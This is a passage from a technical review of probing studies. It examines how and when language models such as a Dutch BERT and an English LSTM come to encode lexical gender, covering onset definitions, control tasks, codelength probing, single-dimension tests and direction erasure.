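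No unit in the table is clearly right. Predictions come closest to measuring the training signal, since the loss comes only from them. But each BERT prediction draws on words from both sides, and its error changes how the model processes all of those words. Counting words ignores repetition. By epoch 20 the Dutch model has been through the same books 20 times, while the English model reached its plateau after three passes through a text almost four times as long. A new pass can mask different words but adds no new sentences, so the model has only eight occurrences of *barones* ("baroness") to learn from, however long it trains. A small corpus could therefore slow the encoding of gender even if the architecture made no difference.

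The choice of unit also affects where to look for the English phases in the Dutch model. The English formation phase ended after about 24 million words. The Dutch model processes its 24 millionth word early in its second epoch, but it makes its 24 millionth prediction only in epoch 8 if each word is in one window, or near the end of epoch 2 if each word is in four.

### What "gradual" might mean

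Klein and colleagues may call a rise gradual if it is spread evenly over the period before the plateau, however long that period is. The Dutch accuracy rises by 42 points, from 0.50 to 0.92. At least 18 of those points, or about 43% of the rise, come in the first two epochs, which are the first tenth of the period. If the English probe also starts at chance, about 81% of its rise comes in the first third of its period. Both curves are steepest near the beginning, but the figures cover different fractions of the period, so we cannot tell from them which curve is more even.

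The English curve is also an average of three models, so it could rise smoothly even if each model improved suddenly but at a different time. The Dutch curve comes from a single model, and training with another seed might produce a curve that has a different shape or reaches its plateau at a different epoch.

Even with a common unit and several seeds, the two probes would measure slightly different things. The English probe uses input embeddings, while the Dutch one uses final-layer vectors. Their word lists also differ. Van der Wal and colleagues recorded when each word moved a set distance from the boundary. For a classifier that used only the most informative number in the embeddings, "her" and "she" did so first, and "duchess" was among the last. The Dutch list lacks these pronouns, and leaving out the words that an English model separates first could make the Dutch accuracy rise later.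 Klein and colleagues also required their probe to classify wholly unseen words, which van der Wal and colleagues may not have done, and this could have the same effect.

Van der Wal's thesis comes closest to a direct comparison. It repeats part of the English analysis on transformers (the family of models that includes BERT), using the MultiBERTs and the smallest Pythia model. The probes use input embeddings, as they did for the LSTM. But the earliest BERT checkpoint in the analysis is at step 20,000, after about 2.6 billion tokens, and the earliest Pythia checkpoint is at step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion. The LSTM had reached its plateau after about a tenth as many tokens, so the comparison does not show how quickly gender emerges in a transformer. Van der Wal also warns that the models differ in size and training data as well as architecture, which makes the effects hard to separate.

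The evidence shows only that this BERT needed more epochs than this LSTM, and probably more text, to reach a similar probe accuracy, which is a narrower claim than the Dutch paper makes. Klein and colleagues do not report the training details needed to tell whether BERT also needed more predictions, and no evidence so far connects the difference to the architecture. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same text, fit the same probe to the same words, and plot accuracy against words and predictions as well as epochs.

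### A plateau is not an onset

Over many epochs of training, a linear boundary fitted to some words gets better at separating others by gender. Saying that gender becomes linearly separable at a single epoch, such as epoch 20, therefore requires a definition of "linearly separable." In the strict geometric sense, the 62 Dutch words may be separable in 768 dimensions even before training. For unseen words, the separation is still imperfect at epoch 20, when an accuracy of 0.92 means that about 800 of the 9,968 occurrences are on the wrong side of the boundary.

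One option is to define onset as the first checkpoint at which accuracy is clearly above chance, given the noise. Dutch accuracy at the end of epoch 2 is 18 points above chance, which is three standard deviations even if one standard deviation is six points, the cautious estimate. By this definition, onset is no later than epoch 2. The definition suits someone who wants to know when the model's final layer first contains any general information about gender, but the date depends on the size of the test as well as on the model, because a longer word list would make a smaller rise detectable.

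Another option is the point at which accuracy rises fastest. In the values that Klein and colleagues report, accuracy rises by an average of about 9 points per epoch up to epoch 2 and 1.3 points per epoch from then until epoch 20, so the steepest part is probably in the first two epochs. This definition does not require a threshold, but it requires closely spaced checkpoints, and a single noisy value can move the date. It also works badly when accuracy rises at a steady rate, because no point stands out.

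A researcher could instead take the first checkpoint that reaches 95% of the final accuracy. For the Dutch model, this threshold is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874. A straight line from epoch 2 to epoch 20 crosses it at about epoch 17, and a curve that rises quickly and then flattens would cross it earlier. A probe at chance already has 54% of the final accuracy, so a stricter version would require 95% of the rise above chance, which puts the threshold at 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.899. Either version can give a date only after training has finished, and the date could change if longer training improved the model's accuracy.

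The same definitions give these dates for the two models:

| Definition of onset | Dutch BERT | English LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above chance | by the end of epoch 2 | during epoch 1 |
| Steepest average rise between reported values | epochs 1–2 | epoch 1 |
| 95% of final accuracy | between epochs 2 and 20 | between epochs 1 and 3 |
| Start of the plateau | about epoch 20 | about epoch 3 |

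For the Dutch model, the earliest and latest dates are at least 18 epochs apart. Epoch 20 is a reasonable estimate of when the probe stops improving much. A steep fall in the model's validation loss also ends then, so this epoch may matter beyond the probe. But citing it as the time when gender first appears would be misleading.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which traces how linguistic representations emerge in language models, selects checkpoints for closer study by plotting task accuracy alongside the correlation between middle-layer activations at every pair of checkpoints. A sudden fall in correlation between neighbouring checkpoints indicates that the model's representations have reorganised. The fall alone would be a poor way to date the encoding of gender, because the reorganisation might concern something else, such as syntax. If it coincided with a jump in the gender probe's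 accuracy, it would be better evidence of a sudden change than the jump alone.

The date also depends on what the test examples require. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* applied the same kind of probe to several sets of sentence pairs in one series of OLMo 2 checkpoints. Onset was at step 1,000 when the sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". It was at step 5,000 when they described the same act with different motives, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them. Repeating the analysis with four random seeds put onset for this second set between steps 4,000 and 7,000. The Dutch word list resembles the easier set, since the gender of *moeder* ("mother") is part of the word. A probe for referential gender, which the model would have to work out from the rest of the sentence, might well give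 a later date.

To examine what happens after accuracy levels off, the same study adds random noise to the vectors and records how much is needed to bring the probe's accuracy below 0.60. Accuracy on the single-word pairs was about 95% by step 4,000, but the amount of noise needed kept changing until the last checkpoint, at step 36,000. Most of this later change reflected the scale of the vectors, because a fixed amount of noise has less effect on larger vectors. Once the study adjusted for scale, the later trend largely flattened. Klein and colleagues report only accuracy, so their curve does not show whether the female and male vectors continued to move apart after epoch 20.

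## Does high classifier accuracy show that the model has learned gender?

High accuracy alone does not show that the model has learned gender. A linear probe is itself a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from labelled examples rather than what the language model learned from text. The Dutch study rules out the simplest version of this problem by testing on unseen words, and its remaining design weaknesses are too small to explain an accuracy of 0.92. But that figure comes from only 62 words, so accuracy on Dutch gendered words in general could plausibly be from about 0.85 to 0.99.

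The general objection, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from a model's vectors if they preserve everything about the input.

This objection applies especially to lexical gender, because a word's lexical gender depends only on the word itself. A vector that identifies the word as *tante* ("aunt") also identifies it as female. Vectors that identify each word therefore contain all the information about lexical gender, even in a model with random weights. Training can change how that information is arranged. If training brings the female words together on one side, a boundary fitted to some of them will also work for the others.

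### Comparing with an untrained model

One way to check whether a probe's accuracy depends on what the model learned is to fit the same probe to a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang did this with ELMo, a recurrent model that computes contextual embeddings, using the task of labelling each word's part of speech. A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, compared with 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's fixed word vectors. Training those layers therefore raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most words in the test text also occur in the text used to fit the probe, so a probe that can identify a word can score well by assigning it its usual part of speech.

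The Dutch study includes a similar comparison because its series begins with a nearly untrained BERT. The word list and fitting procedure stay the same throughout, so the rise in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.92 must come from training the language model.

The starting accuracy of 0.50 also makes sense only if the probe was tested on words it had not been fitted on. Klein and colleagues write that they compute accuracy on the full set of extracted vectors, which could mean the vectors they used to fit the probe. But in that case accuracy should have started near 1, because even in an untrained BERT, the vectors for different words should differ enough for a linear probe to separate 62 words it was fitted on almost perfectly.

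### Giving the words random labels

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. The labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words one at a time. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

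| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so nearly all of the larger probe's extra power goes into memorising. This supports the choice of linear probes in the gender studies, although a linear probe can also memorise a great deal. Its 71.2% accuracy on the random task is far above chance with 45 possible labels.

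Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity, at 31.4. The untrained network's selectivity is only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the way to find out whether a probe's accuracy merely reflects its capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a trained prompt. This method predicted 74.48% of random labels correctly, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, and it therefore questions the assumption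 that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A model's vectors carry the identity of words, so a method that reads the vectors well will also do well on random labels.

An ordinary control task would add little to the Dutch study. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on random labels only for words that occur in its fitting data. A word-grouped split keeps those words out of the test set, so the expected control accuracy is 50%, and selectivity is just the accuracy on the real labels minus 50 percentage points.

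A more informative control would match any structure the probe might use. In another field, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Whether a state helped depended partly on its position in the reasoning, so one of the controls assigns one random label to all states at the same position. Any accuracy above that control's must come from something other than position.

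Random labels for the Dutch list should match its word families. A researcher could give one random label to *vader* ("father") and all its compounds, another to *moeder* ("mother") and its compounds, and do the same for *zoon* ("son") and *dochter* ("daughter"). These four families make up 24% of the occurrences. A probe that recognised every family member and guessed the rest would reach 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is 30 percentage points below an accuracy of 0.92.

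The researcher should also repeat the random labelling many times. *Refit the Probe* (2026) randomly shuffled the labels ten times for each of three model seeds, and on its two-way task the mean control accuracy was always within 0.2 points of 50%. With only 62 words, accuracy on single Dutch runs would vary much more, and the spread would show how often a high score occurs by chance.

### Compounds that share word pieces

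The word-grouped split can still put *schoonvader* ("father-in-law") in the test group and its relatives in the fitting data, and BERT's word pieces may make this problem worse. If the vocabulary splits *schoonvader* into *schoon* and *vader*, and *stiefvader* ("stepfather") into *stief* and *vader*, the two words share an input embedding. After averaging, half of each word's final vector would come from the shared piece. (BERT's standard vocabulary marks pieces that continue a word, so the *vader* inside *schoonvader* has a different input embedding from the separate word *vader*.)

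Klein and colleagues do not report which words the vocabulary splits. The rarest compounds are the most likely to be split, and the six that begin with *stief-* or *peet-* account for only 138 of the 9,968 occurrences. Even if the classifier got all of these right only because the words share pieces, they could add less than one point to the overall accuracy.

The published word counts also suggest that word families as a whole can explain only a small part of the result. Suppose the probe classified every occurrence of all 18 family words correctly, but only because of the families. To reach 0.92 overall, it would still have to classify about 89% of the occurrences of the other 44 words correctly. Setting aside *man*, *vrouw* ("woman") and the three words that contain them, such as *mevrouw* ("madam"), lowers this only to 88%. These figures are inferences from the design, since Klein and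 colleagues do not report accuracy for individual words.

Training will also tend to give similar vectors to words that share no pieces but occur in similar sentences, such as *opa* ("grandpa") and *grootvader* ("grandfather"). The model has learned this similarity, but it might be narrower than gender. Fourteen of the 31 pairs are family relations, and a probe could sort many of them by whether they resemble male or female relatives. A stricter test would fit the probe on family relations alone and see whether it could classify words such as *monnik* ("monk") and *koningin* ("queen").

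### How precise is 0.92?

Klein and colleagues give no error bars for the accuracy. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of independent observations.

Since occurrences of the same word are not independent, the cautious choice for *n* is the number of words, 62. The standard error is then √(0.92 × 0.08/62) = 0.034, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.99. Frequent words count for more in the accuracy, which reduces the effective number of words to about 53, but the interval hardly changes. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate than this simple formula for proportions near 1, runs from about 0.83 to 0.97.

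These ranges are also inferred from the design. They may be too wide, because a word's occurrences need not all fall on the same side of the boundary. But they cover only variation from the choice of words, and training another BERT with a different random seed would add more. The uncertainty matters most when comparing 0.92 with the English model's 93%, because a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful here. It matters less for the rise during training, because the same words appear at every checkpoint, so a word that is hard to classify lowers the whole curve.

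### Counting bits instead of errors

A probe can reach the same accuracy at two checkpoints even if it needs a hundred examples at one and thousands at the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. Minimum description length is the principle of choosing the class of models that allows the shortest code for the data (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). In probing, the data are the labels, and the codelength is the number of bits needed to transmit them.

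Imagine that Alice has the vectors of some words and their gender labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block, Bob has no examples to learn from, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of classes. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. They refit the probe after each block. Alice never has to send the probe, because Bob can fit an identical one. The total is the online codelength:

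*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | **x**ⱼ).

Here *t*ᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability from a probe fitted to those labels. The outer sum runs over all blocks but the last, and the inner sum runs over the labels in block *i* + 1. A label takes one bit to send if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and 0.15 bits if the probe gives it 0.9. A confident mistake takes many more bits, for example 3.3 if the probe gives the right label a probability of only 0.1.

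Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each female or male. Encoding them without the model's vectors takes 1,000 bits. The table uses invented but typical probabilities to show how the vectors might reduce this to 400 bits.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe was fitted on | Typical probability of the right label | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | none | 0.50 | 1.0 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 75 |
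| 251–500 | 250 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 100 |

At an earlier checkpoint, the probe might do no better than guessing until it had 500 examples and then do just as well as in the last row. The first 500 labels would take 500 bits and the rest 100, or 600 in total. Accuracy on the last 500 labels could be identical at the two checkpoints, but the codelength would be shorter at the later one because gender is easier to extract there. Researchers can also use codelength to follow a model after accuracy has levelled off.

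Voita and Titov tested codelength on Hewitt and Liang's control task. Using ELMo's fixed word vectors, a nonlinear probe correctly predicted 93.7% of the real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% of the random labels. Judged by accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode random labels better than parts of speech. Codelength, however, was shorter for the real labels (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits), as it should be. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

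Codelength also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online codelengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The variational code, a second way to calculate codelength, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It mostly agreed with the online code, but on ELMo's second layer, in a task about which expressions refer to the same thing, it gave the untrained network a slightly shorter code than the trained one.

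Klein and colleagues could add codelength to their study with little extra work. A support vector machine doesn't produce probabilities, so they would need another linear classifier, such as logistic regression. They would also have to order the labels carefully. If the occurrences were in random order, the early blocks would soon include most of the 62 words, and the codelength would largely measure how fast the probe memorises them. Sending all occurrences of one word before moving to the next would keep the advantage of the word-grouped split.

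*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) trained a probe to predict a profession's stereotypical gender from RoBERTa's vector for the profession word, with the pronouns in the sentence masked. The paper ordered the data so that new professions appeared gradually, and the probe had to predict labels for professions it had not yet been trained on.

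Orgad and colleagues report compression, which is the codelength without the vectors divided by the codelength with them, so the 400-bit example has a compression of 2.5. The pretrained RoBERTa scored 0.96 and an untrained one 0.83. Both values are below 1, so encoding the labels took more bits with the vectors than without them. For 1,000 labels, it would take about 1,040 bits with the pretrained model's vectors and 1,200 with the untrained model's. After Orgad and colleagues trained the model further to link pronouns to professions, compression rose to 1.98. The test could therefore detect stereotypical gender, but the probe did not find it in a usable form in the pretrained vectors.

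### Gender in biographies

Orgad and colleagues obtained very different values when they probed the same kind of model for the gender of a person in a biography. Compression was 10.12 for the pretrained RoBERTa and 5.61 for the untrained one. Even random weights shortened the code for 1,000 labels to about 178 bits, and training shortened it further to about 99.

The untrained model does so well because each subject's gender label was inferred from the pronouns in the biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected these biographies from the web. In one of its examples, Nancy Lee is a nurse and "She graduated from Lehigh University". Unless researchers remove names and pronouns, the text still contains the word that determined the label. A network with random weights can preserve traces of "she" or "he" in the biography's vector, and a probe needs only to detect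 those traces.

This is referential gender, because it belongs to Nancy Lee and not to the word "nurse". Naowarat and colleagues, who use the same biographies, call it social gender and distinguish it from linguistic gender. The Dutch probe is tested on words it was not fitted on, such as *tante*, whereas "she" appears both in the biographies used to fit a probe and in those used to test it. So a probe on random weights can classify the biographies well, even though accuracy is only at chance at the start of the Dutch study.

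Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also report compression values for each layer on these biographies, but their formula contradicts their interpretation. They define compression as the online codelength divided by the codelength from guessing, so lower values should mean that gender information is more accessible. They instead treat higher values as a sign of more gender information, and they report 23.47 for the last layer of BERT-base. Under their formula, encoding 1,000 labels using that layer would take 23,470 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for guessing.

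The numbers make sense if the ratio is inverted to match Voita and Titov's definition. A value of 23.47 then means that 1,000 labels take about 43 bits to encode. BERT-large's last layer, at 23.08, needs almost the same number of bits. The plotted values for RoBERTa-base reach about 10, close to the 10.12 that Orgad and colleagues found. The formula in the paper is therefore almost certainly upside down, and the paper's conclusions about which layers encode gender most strongly are unaffected.

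Each network has a dip near its end, where the untrained version has the shorter code. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this dip as a sign that models first suppress gender and then reconstruct it in the last layer.

"Suppress" is too strong if it means the information disappears. Each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer below, so the last layer could not recover a person's gender if it were missing from the layer before. That earlier layer must still contain the information, either in a form that is harder for the probe to extract or in vectors at other positions in the text. The probe may do worse on a trained layer than on a random one simply because the trained layer mainly represents other properties of the biography.

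## Is gender held in one dimension or spread over many?

In the English recurrent model, one of the 650 numbers in each word's embedding separates female from male words almost as well as all 650 together, but no single number does this in the Dutch BERT. This difference depends on the axes used to measure each model's vectors. A linear probe finds one direction that separates the words well in both models, and later work on an English BERT suggests that removing one well-chosen direction takes away most of the linear information about gender.

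### Testing one dimension at a time

Each number in a vector is a dimension, also called a unit. At each checkpoint, both studies compared a classifier that used all the dimensions with one that used only the best dimension and one that used all but the best. A linear classifier with a single dimension can only set a threshold and label words on one side female and words on the other male.

| Dimensions used | English LSTM (input embeddings) | Dutch BERT (final layer) |
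|---|---|---|
| All | about 93% | just above 92% |
| Best only | about 90% | above 77% |
| All but the best | lower than the best alone from epoch 2 | above 92% |

Van der Wal and colleagues call the dimension that best predicts gender in the English model the gender unit. A classifier that uses only this unit starts at chance and rises gradually to about 90% accuracy after four epochs. A classifier that uses all the other dimensions starts level with the full classifier but loses accuracy during epoch 1, and the gender unit's classifier overtakes it in epoch 2. Training therefore concentrated most of the gender information in one unit and left some in the rest.

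The best single dimension in the Dutch model is 211, which passes 77% accuracy by epoch 100. Removing it barely changes the accuracy of the remaining 767. Four other dimensions (270, 586, 721 and 604) also do fairly well alone. Klein and colleagues conclude that BERT has no single gender unit.

The 77% accuracy somewhat overstates dimension 211's lead over chance, because that dimension is the best of 768. With 62 words, the standard deviation of a chance-level accuracy could be as high as six points. The largest of 768 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 768 useless dimensions could reach about 70% by luck. Dimension 211 probably does still carry gender information.

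### The result depends on the axes

In the invented example from the first section, "mother" was at (1, 3), "aunt" at (3, 5), "father" at (3, 1) and "uncle" at (5, 3). A threshold on either number alone classifies at most three of the four words correctly. Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new first number is the old first number minus the old second, divided by √2. It is −1.4 for "mother" and "aunt" and +1.4 for "father" and "uncle", so it classifies all four correctly, and the new second number is useless for telling them apart by gender. Gender now seems to be held in one dimension instead of spread over two, although the distances between the words haven't changed.

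The test is therefore informative only if a model's axes are special in some way. The mathematics of the transformer architecture suggests that single coordinates of the vectors passed between layers should be no more likely to encode information than random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) finds that these coordinates do have special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update for each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then reverses the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. BERT's axes may therefore be meaningful, but training won't necessarily align gender with one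 of them.

Removing one dimension is also a weak test when several carry similar information. Suppose the female and male values on each dimension form two bell curves, and the dimensions vary independently. Four dimensions that each reach 77% accuracy would reach 93% together, and five would reach 95%, so removing one of the five would lower accuracy by only two points. The Dutch result could come from a handful of dimensions about as accurate as dimension 211 or from hundreds of weaker ones. Klein and colleagues could distinguish these cases by removing the best 5, 20 and 100 dimensions and plotting the accuracy.

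### How many directions must be removed?

Removing a whole direction from the vectors is a test that doesn't depend on the axes. Naowarat and colleagues did this with BERT's vectors for the web biographies from the previous section. A probe using all the dimensions predicted the subject's gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. They found a gender direction in several ways, including the two below.

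| How the direction was found | Accuracy using only the direction | Accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| LEACE (a method for erasing information) | 99.3% | 58.6% |

The first and second rows support different conclusions about the same vectors. In the first, removing a direction that predicts gender almost perfectly makes almost no difference, which suggests that gender is highly redundant. The second row suggests that one direction holds most of the gender information.

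The explanation comes from *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the second method and proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. With two classes, the means differ by a single vector, δ, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out that this is the direction to remove. Removing it is enough in any number of dimensions and for any choice of axes.

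For two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to

*r*(**x**) = **x** − δ ⟨*v*, **x** − μ⟩ / ⟨*v*, δ⟩, with *v* = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the mean of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The method measures how far a vector lies along *v* and subtracts the corresponding amount of δ. These can be quite different directions. If the class means differ on many dimensions, a probe gives more weight to those where other variation is small. Removing the probe's direction takes away the combination it relied on, but the means still differ elsewhere, and a new probe can use that difference.

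In the invented example, the female mean is (2, 4) and the male mean is (4, 2), so δ is (2, −2), which is parallel to the gender direction *w*. Removing this direction moves "mother" and "father" both to (2, 2), and "aunt" and "uncle" both to (4, 4).

The guarantee covers only the vectors used to compute the means. Naowarat and colleagues tested on other biographies, which is why 58.6% is still five points above the baseline. A nonlinear classifier might recover more. Even so, the theorem weakens one conclusion of the Dutch paper. Klein and colleagues say their result agrees with an earlier claim that gender is distributed over hundreds of directions. The work behind that claim removed one probe direction after another, and it may have needed many rounds partly because of which directions it removed. The Dutch test shows that no single axis is essential, but it leaves open whether removing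 one direction would be enough.

One number can also summarise gender when the information is spread across a whole model. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) gave BERT sentences in which a name determined whether the hidden word was "he" or "she". For each sentence they computed the gradient, which is the list of changes to the model's weights that would make the right pronoun more probable, and they trained a small network to compress this list into a single number between −1 and +1. For BERT-base, this number correlated at 0.957 with the pronoun's gender. The correlation fell to 0.713 when the test also included words unrelated to gender, which should score zero. Drechsel and Herbold call the number a feature neuron, but it is outside BERT and draws on weights from every layer, so it is compatible with the Dutch finding that BERT has no gender unit.

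### Why do the two models differ?

The most specific explanation involves the English model's shared embeddings, the vectors it uses both to read words and to predict them. To score "she" as the next word, the model multiplies each number in its output vector by the matching number in the embedding of "she" and adds the products. An LSTM's gates control each number in the output vector separately. One output unit could therefore respond to evidence that the text is about a woman and, through the matching dimension of the embeddings, raise the scores of "she", "her" and "mother" together. This is an inference from the architecture, but it would explain why gender came to be encoded in a single dimension.

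Standard BERT also reuses its input embeddings for prediction, but it first passes the final-layer vector through another layer, which can mix the dimensions freely. The model can therefore encode gender along any direction in the final layer without making the predictions worse.

How widely gender is spread may also depend on whether a word's vector reflects the sentence it appears in. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, measured how many dimensions a probe needs for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in 36 languages. They added dimensions one at a time, choosing the most helpful each time. About 10 were enough for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, compared with about 35 for the final layer of multilingual BERT, where the vector reflects the sentence. With only two dimensions,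 the probe got about twice as much information from fastText as from BERT, but with 50 the difference nearly disappeared.

This supports the idea that fixed vectors are more concentrated, although fastText and BERT differ in much more than context. FastText's vectors have 300 dimensions and BERT's have 768, so the shares of dimensions, about 3% for fastText and 5% for BERT, are closer than the counts. Gender was one of the few properties that BERT encoded better than fastText when the probe used 50 dimensions. The study measured grammatical gender, so its numbers may not apply to words like "mother" and "uncle".

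There is less evidence that language explains the difference. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) compared 43 languages in multilingual models and found significant overlap between the dimensions that encode a grammatical category in different languages. The overlap varied with the category, the similarity of the languages and the amount of training data. Switching language within one model therefore need not change which dimensions encode a category. But training one model on several languages encourages it to reuse dimensions, and this pressure is absent when separate models are trained on English and Dutch.

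The word lists could also be a cause, because the Dutch list lacks the pronouns that the English gender unit separated first. An easy first test would be to probe the Dutch model's input embeddings with the same words. If a gender unit appeared there, the type of vector would be the likely explanation. If not, the next step would be to train an LSTM on the Dutch books, with and without shared embeddings.

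### Is female gender more concentrated than male gender?

Both studies report that female gender is concentrated in few dimensions and male gender is spread over many. In the English model, the gender unit mainly distinguishes female words, and the other dimensions mainly male words. Van der Wal and colleagues explain this with earlier evidence that language models treat masculine as the default. On this account, a model predicts a feminine word only after explicit evidence for it, and one dimension is enough to represent that evidence.

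The English list consists of pairs, so neither gender greatly outnumbers the other. An intervention by van der Wal and colleagues also supports the asymmetry. When they removed one gender direction from the embeddings, the scores of female-stereotyped occupations fell sharply, while the average male bias of male-stereotyped ones rose. However, each group contained only four occupations.

Klein and colleagues base their version on recall, which is the share of a class that a classifier labels correctly. They computed female and male recall for each of the 768 one-dimensional classifiers at epoch 50 and sorted the dimensions into 30 clusters. Male recall was high across many dimensions. Female recall varied widely, from a maximum of 0.74 to below 0.1 in several dimensions. They interpret this to mean that male is a diffuse, unmarked default and that the model encodes female more specifically.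 ("Unmarked" is the linguistic term for the plainer form of a pair, such as *verpleger* beside *verpleegster*.)

But a dimension with no gender information could produce the same pattern. The data contain 5,170 male and 4,798 female vectors, and Klein and colleagues don't mention weighting the classes to correct for this. If a dimension is useless, the support vector machine sets its weight to zero and chooses only the constant *b*. For *b* between −1 and 1, the hinge losses add up to

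5,170(1 − *b*) + 4,798(1 + *b*) = 9,968 − 372*b*,

which is lowest at *b* = 1. The classifier then labels everything male, so male recall is 100% and female recall is 0%.

The effect also occurs in dimensions that carry only a little information. The table shows what the same method would give if the female and male values formed two equally wide bell curves and the penalty on large weights were negligible. These values are calculated from those assumptions, not taken from the Dutch study.

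| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Female recall | Male recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.15 | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 70% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 66% | 56% |
| 1.48 | 76% | 79% | 77% |

Each of these dimensions separates the two genders symmetrically, and the gap in recall comes entirely from the small surplus of male vectors. A dimension as accurate as 211 would have a female recall of about 0.76, close to the maximum that Klein and colleagues report. High male recall across many dimensions may therefore mean that those dimensions contain little information about either gender.

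This is an inference, and real data will be less tidy. For example, if the recall values come from the five word-grouped fits, female vectors may outnumber male ones in some of them, and a classifier fitted to a useless dimension would then label everything female. Refitting the 768 classifiers with equal total weight for each class would show whether the imbalance matters. Each female vector would count about 1.08 times as much as a male one. If this removed the gap in recall, the Dutch results would no longer be evidence for the asymmetry.

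If the gap remained, the male-default account would still need a comparison with neutral words. A two-class test can show that female and male words differ on a dimension, but not which group the dimension marks. To find out whether it marks female words in particular, researchers would have to check whether male words have the same values on it as words like "table" and "person". Dutch feminine suffixes can explain little here, because only four of the 31 female words on the list have one (*koningin*, *prinses*, *barones* and *hertogin*), and they supply 9% of the female vectors.

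*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) does include a neutral class. It studies Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which predict each word from the words before it. It looks for neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer that respond more strongly to one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or neutral) than to the other two. The model computes each of these neurons separately with a nonlinear function, so the axes are less arbitrary than those of BERT's final layer. Typically under 0.5% of neurons passed the threshold, most of them in the earliest layers.

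On one of the two datasets, Qwen had far more feminine neurons than masculine or neutral ones. You et al. suggest that the model may need more dedicated neurons to produce feminine forms. That fits the idea of a male default, but it is the opposite of female gender being concentrated in a few places. If a male default can explain both patterns, counting dimensions or neurons is a poor way to test for it.

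## Does the gender direction stay the same during training?

The gender direction probably changes a lot early in training and less later, but for BERT this is an inference from other properties. Klein and colleagues fit a new direction at every checkpoint and report how accurately each one classifies words, but they do not report how the directions compare. No one seems to have published the angles between one BERT model's gender directions at different checkpoints.

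A probe's accuracy can stay the same while the gender direction turns, because researchers fit a new probe each time they measure it. For example, if further training rotated the four gendered words of the invented example by a quarter turn without changing the distances between them, a new probe would be as accurate as the old one, even though the direction had turned.

| Word | Earlier vector | Later vector | Later vector scored with the earlier *w*, (1, −1) | Later vector scored with a new *w*, (1, 1) |
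|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | −4 | −2 |
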